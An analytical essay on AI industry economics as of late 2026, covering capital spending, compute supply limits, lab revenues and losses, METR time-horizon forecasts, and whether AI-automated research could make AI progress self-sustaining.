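If agents take on longer tasks, running them will require many more chips, in addition to those that train the next models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year and have indicated another large increase in 2027.

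SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more, which would bring the total for 2026 to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense. Some of the total pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Forecasters have so far guessed too low. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* reports that Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

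AI chip sales show a similar pattern when measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold growth a year. In 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest chips. Growth in new computing capacity therefore slowed sharply after 2023, shortly before capability gains sped up. This slowdown did not hold back the best models, partly because the leading developers were using a growing share of the industry's chips.

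### How much further spending can rise

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), industry-wide AI capital expenditure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US output. If spending starts at $1 trillion and grows by a factor of f each year, it reaches X trillion dollars after ln X / ln f years. The table uses $33 trillion for US output and $120 trillion for world output.

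| Share of output | Spending needed | Years if spending doubles annually | Years if it grows 70% annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of US output | $1.65 trillion | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% of US output | $3.3 trillion | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 5% of world output | $6 trillion | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 10% of world output | $12 trillion | 3.6 | 4.7 |

If AI spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and then grows 70% a year, it would reach 10% of US output in 2029 and 10% of world output in late 2031. Allowing for 5% annual economic growth delays these dates by at most six months. The limit on spending isn't necessarily 5% or 10% of output, but the world invests only about a quarter of its output in total, including in houses, roads and factories. At 10% of world output, AI would take up two-fifths of that investment.

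Companies also have to earn back what they spend. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical spending goes on servers and network equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centers, which last between seven and 40. With that split, $1 trillion of assets would lose about $126 billion of value a year if the data centers lasted 20 years. A 7% return for investors would require another $70 billion in the first year. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so running costs would add about $24 billion a year.

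Each year of trillion-dollar spending therefore needs about $220 billion of annual revenue to justify it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the entire generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. This comparison leaves out some of the money these chips earn, because Google and Meta also use them to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and that income isn't counted as AI revenue. But if spending doubled the following year, the industry would need another $440 billion of annual revenue.

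The large technology companies have so far paid for most of the buildout with cash from their older businesses. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle with the cash their operations generate. The Decoder reported that spending was growing about 70% a year and cash about 23%, which put spending on course to overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. That projection was roughly right. In that quarter, capital expenditure exceeded operating cash flow at four of the five biggest spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX), and only Microsoft had cash left over.

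Suppose spending and cash flow are both $800 billion a year when they cross, and both keep growing at those rates.

| Years after the crossing | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Amount to borrow or raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.80 trillion | $0.80 trillion | none |
| 1 | $1.36 trillion | $0.98 trillion | $0.38 trillion |
| 2 | $2.31 trillion | $1.21 trillion | $1.10 trillion |
| 3 | $3.93 trillion | $1.49 trillion | $2.44 trillion |

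The companies would have to raise about $3.9 trillion from lenders and shareholders over three years. The first year's gap is almost five times the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 in the largest stock market listing in history. Cash flow will grow faster than 23% if the new data centers pay off, and Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Without faster cash flow growth, 70% growth in spending would become very hard to finance by about 2028, years before spending reached a tenth of world output.

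### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while, because they use only a minority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Even with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share is probably under half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and models that anyone can download.

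OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. Epoch AI supposes that the top two developers hold 20% now and continue to grow a third faster than everyone together. Their share after t years is then

20% × (4/3)^t

If the total stock of AI compute grows threefold a year, the two companies' share of it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. But the computing power of new chips has lately been growing 2.5-fold a year, and growth in the total stock will drift towards that rate. At 2.5-fold growth, the two companies would hold half of all AI compute after two years and 80% after three, around the end of 2028 or early 2029.

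Part of this shift has already happened. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI had built for its own models, along with part of its successor. The deal costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. It gave Anthropic, one of the two leaders, the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips without requiring any new chips to be made.

Once the leading developers have taken over the compute that others were using, their own compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple it would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. It considers this feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point, since developers could still train new models on a fixed amount of compute and chips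 would keep improving.

### Power, memory and building time

AI companies currently can't get all the compute they want. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, but the hourly price of renting a chip also rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which suggests a shortage. Supply has grown faster for some uses, such as running AI agents, for which capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

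In October 2026, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity it wanted. This was a small example of a physical limit on spending rather than a sign of weakening demand.

Memory has become a larger part of the problem, accounting for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Data centers also need large electricity connections, permits and equipment that take years to obtain, so Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack are building on five sites with several developers at once instead of waiting for one. Even so, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

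AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much power as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At $38 billion a gigawatt, $1 trillion a year pays for about 26 more gigawatts annually. Spending of $12 trillion a year, the table's highest figure, would pay for about 315 gigawatts, roughly two-thirds of average US electricity use. Utilities could not connect that much new demand each year by 2031, even if investors were willing to pay. Shortages of power and memory also raise prices, so some of the added spending would buy no extra compute.

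### What slower compute growth would do to AI agents

In late 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derived their result, that METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute, from two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is the compute used for training, A is the algorithmic factor, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation is the semi-endogenous growth model, with compute for experiments, E, in the place of researchers:

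growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

After an adjustment that takes months, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The paper assumes that developers split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so that C and E grow at the same rate. Data from OpenAI for 2018 to 2025 show research compute and the time horizon both rising exponentially. In this model, the two trends can be steady together only if a 1% increase in training compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, ε. Putting the pieces together gives

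growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and takes a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from an earlier study of OpenAI. The growth rate of the horizon is then about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

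For their test, Whitfill and colleagues used 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, whose training compute spanned a roughly 10,000-fold range. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A fit with a single value of ε for all the models explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks.

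The trend may have flattened at the top because compute was becoming less useful, or because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one. Adjusting for the amount of text raised the share explained to 95%, but some flattening remained.

The forecast that agents will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029 is based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Those projections end in 2030, so the paper applies the 2029–2030 growth rate to later years.

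Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone three doublings away at the start of 2028 arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. This is why the delay for month-long tasks at 80% reliability is seven years. The delays also grow if compute becomes less useful at higher levels. When the paper allowed for the flattening in its data, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

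The model assumes that experiments, not people, limit the pace of research. An appendix adds human researchers and finds that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving them out changes little. A larger omission is that, under this assumption, AI systems cannot improve algorithms quickly without more compute. The model also counts only research compute, not the compute that AI systems use when they answer.

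The forecast has proved inaccurate, perhaps because it omits compute per answer. Growth in compute has not slowed, since OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending from 2025 to 2026. Yet in METR's data, the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days instead of seven months. With ε at 0.45 and compute growing fourfold a year, the model can match 129 days only if better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 19-fold a year. The paper estimated 3.5-fold. Its wide confidence interval, from about 2-fold to 37-fold, includes 19-fold, but that is far above the two- to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues cite. More likely, reasoning models gained from using more compute per answer and from reinforcement learning, neither of which the forecasting model includes.

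The best agents in November 2026 could finish tasks of about one working week. A working month of 167 hours is about two doublings longer. If the length of task they can finish keeps doubling every 129 days, agents would reach a working month in the summer of 2027. At half that speed, they would reach it in the spring of 2028. They would take until 2033 only if each doubling took three years. These dates depend on METR's uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people, but an error of a factor of two would shift them by months, not years.

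The 2033 date is therefore obsolete, but the relationship between compute and progress may still hold. If some of the recent speed came from a one-time move to reasoning models, the horizon's growth could slow towards the pace that compute growth supports, then slow further when compute growth slows.

### Revenue, losses and the risk of a cut

Whether spending keeps rising depends partly on revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the most advanced models. Their combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. You and Bye calculate that it grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.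 Customers can be wrong about what a tool is worth, but few will keep paying more for a useless one.

Developers can also use the money to pay for the next model. You and Bye argue that AI would become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stopped improving in August 2027, provided that combined revenue had passed $300 billion by then, because many companies would still be adopting them. They also point out that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's whole economy in about six years. Revenue growth must slow before then, unless AI has transformed the economy.

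Lenders have been willing to bet on this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a company created for the deal borrows $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promises to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth.

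That is good evidence about the mood of lenders in early 2026, but weaker evidence about a downturn. Broadcom's guarantee is worth most when AI companies are struggling, which is when Broadcom's own chip sales would probably be falling too. News in the autumn was also weaker, especially about OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | about $50 billion, end of November 2026 | about $68 billion, third quarter of 2026 |
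| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | loss of $13.5 billion | loss, after earlier profits |
| Cash flow in 2026 | about −$45 billion, forecast for the year | +$3.9 billion, first half |
| Cash | about $130 billion | about $131 billion before the November listing |

The two revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of models sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. OpenAI's revenue, cash flow and cash figures come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, which cites press reports and an unnamed source. OpenAI's loss figure comes from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Anthropic's cash figures come from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which is based on the company's prospectus.

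OpenAI's revenue in November was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below its internal target. The company was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, after lowering the amount and its valuation. OpenAI responds that its business revenue doubled in the third quarter and its advertising is growing rapidly.

Two flat months are weak evidence of a trend at a company whose revenue had tripled in a year, and some of the lost sales may have gone to rivals. But OpenAI may have less time than its cash suggests. At $45 billion a year, its $130 billion would last almost three years. If the outflow doubled each year, as it might if OpenAI keeps multiplying its compute, it would reach $90 billion in 2027 and the cash would run out early in 2028.

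Anthropic is in a stronger position, though its growth also slowed in the third quarter, and Nolan reports that it returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The company has committed to about $800 billion of compute, nearly 12 times its annualized revenue. If sales keep growing as they have, Anthropic can afford this, and Mowshowitz thinks it will need more compute, but if sales stall, the commitments will be very hard to meet.

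Investors have reacted quickly to doubts. On October 30, after the large technology companies reported their spending, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value in a day, although a poor forecast from Intel contributed. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia fell 8% and the data center company CoreWeave fell 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before, which explains part of the drop. The largest spenders have not yet cut their plans for 2027 in response.

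Contracts make a sudden stop unlikely. Google alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September 2026, more than four times its expected capital expenditure for the year, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. Some of these contracts spread energy and inventory purchases over many years, but Google could not quickly cancel most of them. A problem at one developer would also free compute for its rivals, as xAI's did for Anthropic. A severe cut would probably require several of the largest companies to lose confidence at about the same time, which could happen if revenue stalled across the industry.

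Even then, total computing power would keep growing. Suppose chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year and the industry then freezes its spending, while each dollar buys 49% more performance every year. If nobody retires old chips, total computing power grows 1.9-fold in the first year of the freeze, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. If spending halves instead, the total still grows about 45% in the first year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon would grow at about 70% of its old rate in the first year of a freeze, and at about 40% after a halving.

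Progress in the best models could slow by more than that, because developers short of money would be tempted to cut research before service to paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. Most of the rest went to staff. Without the research and training compute, Anthropic would have lost about $1.1 billion instead of $5.2 billion.

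## Whether AI systems doing AI research can offset rising costs

When better chips, seeds and drugs became harder to develop, companies had to pay for more researchers. AI developers have another option, because their product can do part of the research that improves it. Each improvement then supplies some of the extra effort the next one needs. Computers have long helped engineers design chips too, but the chip industry still needed an 18-fold rise in research effort.

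### The condition for self-sustaining progress

In the growth model, a technology improves at the rate αS / A^β. For AI, A can stand for the quality of the software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Suppose research effort S depends on both the effort that money buys, H, and the quality of the software:

S = H × A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) is the percentage by which research effort rises when the software gets 1% better. Putting this into the model gives

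g = αH / A^(β − φ)

The feedback therefore subtracts φ from β. On a fixed budget, progress still slows if φ is smaller than β, but less than it would without AI's help. Progress stays steady if φ equals β and speeds up if φ is larger than β.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so φ is 1. Progress then sustains itself if β is no more than 1, meaning that each doubling of research input at least doubles the software's efficiency. The range of β that fits recent AI progress, about 0.8 to 2, falls on both sides of that threshold.

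The table shows two hypothetical developers with fixed budgets and fully automated research. Each takes a year to double the quality of its software the first time.

| Doubling | Time it takes if β is 0.8 | Time it takes if β is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 24 months |
| Third | 9 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 8 months | 96 months |

The first developer finishes four doublings in a little over three years and keeps getting faster. The second slows down over time and takes 15 years, though it would have taken 85 years without help from AI.

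If spending keeps growing, the steady rate of progress is the growth rate of H divided by β − φ. If β is 2, raising φ from 0 to 1 doubles the progress that a given growth in spending supports. AI research can therefore offset much of the rising difficulty without reaching the threshold.

### How close AI is to the threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to boost research for progress to sustain itself. The estimate assumes that software quality and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, which makes β equal to 1. In Epoch AI's data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. Those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching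 to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The real gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies of AI's effect on engineers had found no clear benefit. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Even if accurate, that would be only 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

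The result depends heavily on the inputs. If software improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite has it, and research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, below the 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each doubling of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

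If each point brings a 9% gain, φ is about 0.56. With β at 1, the same growth in spending would then eventually support software progress 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help. If the gain per point were half as large, progress would be 1.4 times as fast.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outside evidence of such a speed-up. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

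The main measurement uses Anthropic's own variant of the ECI. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

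Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. On those figures, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

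Outsiders cannot check that 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who counts only released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only if unreleased models are included.

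*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

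A one-time near-doubling of the pace of AI progress offsets little of the rise in cost per capability gain. Training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year, so progress that is 1.9 times as fast cancels about six months of that growth. If spending keeps growing at that rate, the pace would also have to rise 3.5-fold every year to keep the cost of a point on the index flat.

A year is also a short period from which to infer a lasting change. The previous acceleration came from reasoning models, a new method that human researchers developed, and such a method can speed up a company's progress for a while. METR's finding covers one company and tasks with clear answers, so progress may have sped up less at other developers and on tasks without clear answers.

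### How much faster researchers work

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025 and applies standard economic models of how coding combines with other work.

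Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could at most double the other work, and would then need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that researchers can partly substitute code for other work. In a common model of partial substitution, output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times as much code with the same amount of other work makes output about 2.8 times as large.

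Kwa describes the assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion, and some METR colleagues disagree. A reader of Kwa's post objected that agents make it easier to try more ideas in code but don't make good ideas more common. If so, researchers could write eight times as much code and make few extra discoveries.

Staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them have similar problems. A survey by METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work became, because finishing an unimportant task in half the time adds little value. METR (2026) also concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such effects. An influential 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

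Experiments can also understate how much AI helps. In a newer study by METR (2026), some developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The study therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much software progress would have to speed up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability grows with training compute multiplied by software quality, so if only software speeds up, it has to speed up by more than capability growth does. To double the pace of capability growth, software would have to improve three times as fast if it had supplied half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 times as fast if it had supplied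 two-thirds.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and compute matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress with the same compute takes nine times the labor. Allowing for a smaller speed-up, the range is roughly four to nine times. Months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that labor must now be about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but the second is self-reported.

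Cotra's calculation also implies that AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain faster progress. If the gain in labor stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find, as it does after any one-time increase in research effort.

### Whether compute remains the bottleneck

AI agents can propose thousands of experiments, but a company can run only as many as its chips allow. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If compute for experiments limits progress, adding more AI agents won't speed it up.

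The outcome depends on how easily labor can replace compute. Suppose a company gets ten times as much research labor but no more compute for experiments. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, its research does not speed up. If they matter equally and partly replace each other, as in Cotra's calculation, research output grows 3.2-fold. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which case is more realistic. Labor replaced compute easily in their baseline model but hardly at all in a second model, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI models. Their data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is more accurate.

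Better software may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new pretraining methods improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this gap is inherent to the methods, capability would eventually level off once compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever more compute. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for different methods.

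People can be a bottleneck too. If humans have to do a tenth of the work, the whole can go at most ten times as fast, however much AI speeds up the rest. Running more copies of the same AI cannot get past that limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better technology, which gives developers more AI research from each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

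The main reply to the compute argument is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, such as choosing text to train a small language model. The tested model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt got 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

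Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically reached an equally good result in less than half the computing time. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Across 20 models, efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

Other results from the same study are less dramatic. The quality of the final result, regardless of compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from chance. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, efficiency roughly halved for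 both models they tested, though four problems are too few to be sure. Researchers at AI companies usually have to invent their own measure of success and run experiments on thousands of chips.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic built a different test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Such choices are hard to grade, because human researchers would agree with those judgments only an estimated 77% of the time.

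Jaffe and Sherburn find that since December 2025, a model's efficiency with experiments has doubled for every 4.6 points on the ECI, or about 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues had left this effect out of their threshold for self-sustaining AI research. With it included, Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that AI research would sustain itself if one extra point of capability were worth as much as running 21% more AI researchers. Existing estimates of that value range from 15% to 30%.

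The calculation assumes that AI directs every experiment and that the company pays no human researchers. If a third of spending still goes to people, progress can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. They probably take more than that today, given how OpenAI splits its spending. The TasteVal trend therefore weakens the compute argument but doesn't refute it, and the step from mostly to fully automated research makes a large difference.

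METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

### Rising spending as evidence against self-improvement

El Louadi argues against explosive self-improvement on the grounds that each benchmark point costs more than it used to, when it should cost less if AI were making research easier. But companies choose how much to spend, and they spend more when research pays better. Cunningham and colleagues expect self-sustaining progress to attract more investment.

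Suppose a developer gains P × √S capability points a year from a research budget of S billion dollars, earns V billion dollars from each point, and sets the budget to maximize profit. That budget is (V × P / 2)² billion dollars, and the cost per point is V / 2 billion dollars, whatever the value of P.

| Case | Budget | Points a year | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (P = 2, V = 2) | $4 billion | 4 | $1 billion |
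| AI makes research twice as productive (P = 4) | $16 billion | 16 | $1 billion |
| Research becomes half as productive (P = 1) | $1 billion | 1 | $1 billion |
| Each point earns twice as much (V = 4) | $16 billion | 8 | $2 billion |

Research productivity does not affect the cost per point in this example. When AI makes research easier, the developer keeps buying progress until the last point costs as much as it earns. The cost per point rises only when points become more valuable, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic did grow 50-fold between the start of 2024 and August 2026.

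Real companies do not follow the formula exactly, because they compete for customers, depend on investors' moods, and can misjudge what a point will earn. The example still shows that a rising cost per point is compatible with AI making research easier, harder or neither. It also doesn't support the claim that AI progress has become self-sustaining, because that claim is about what happens when budgets stop growing. A much better test would be for a developer to keep its budget flat for a year while the AI systems doing its research kept improving, but no leading developer has yet done this.
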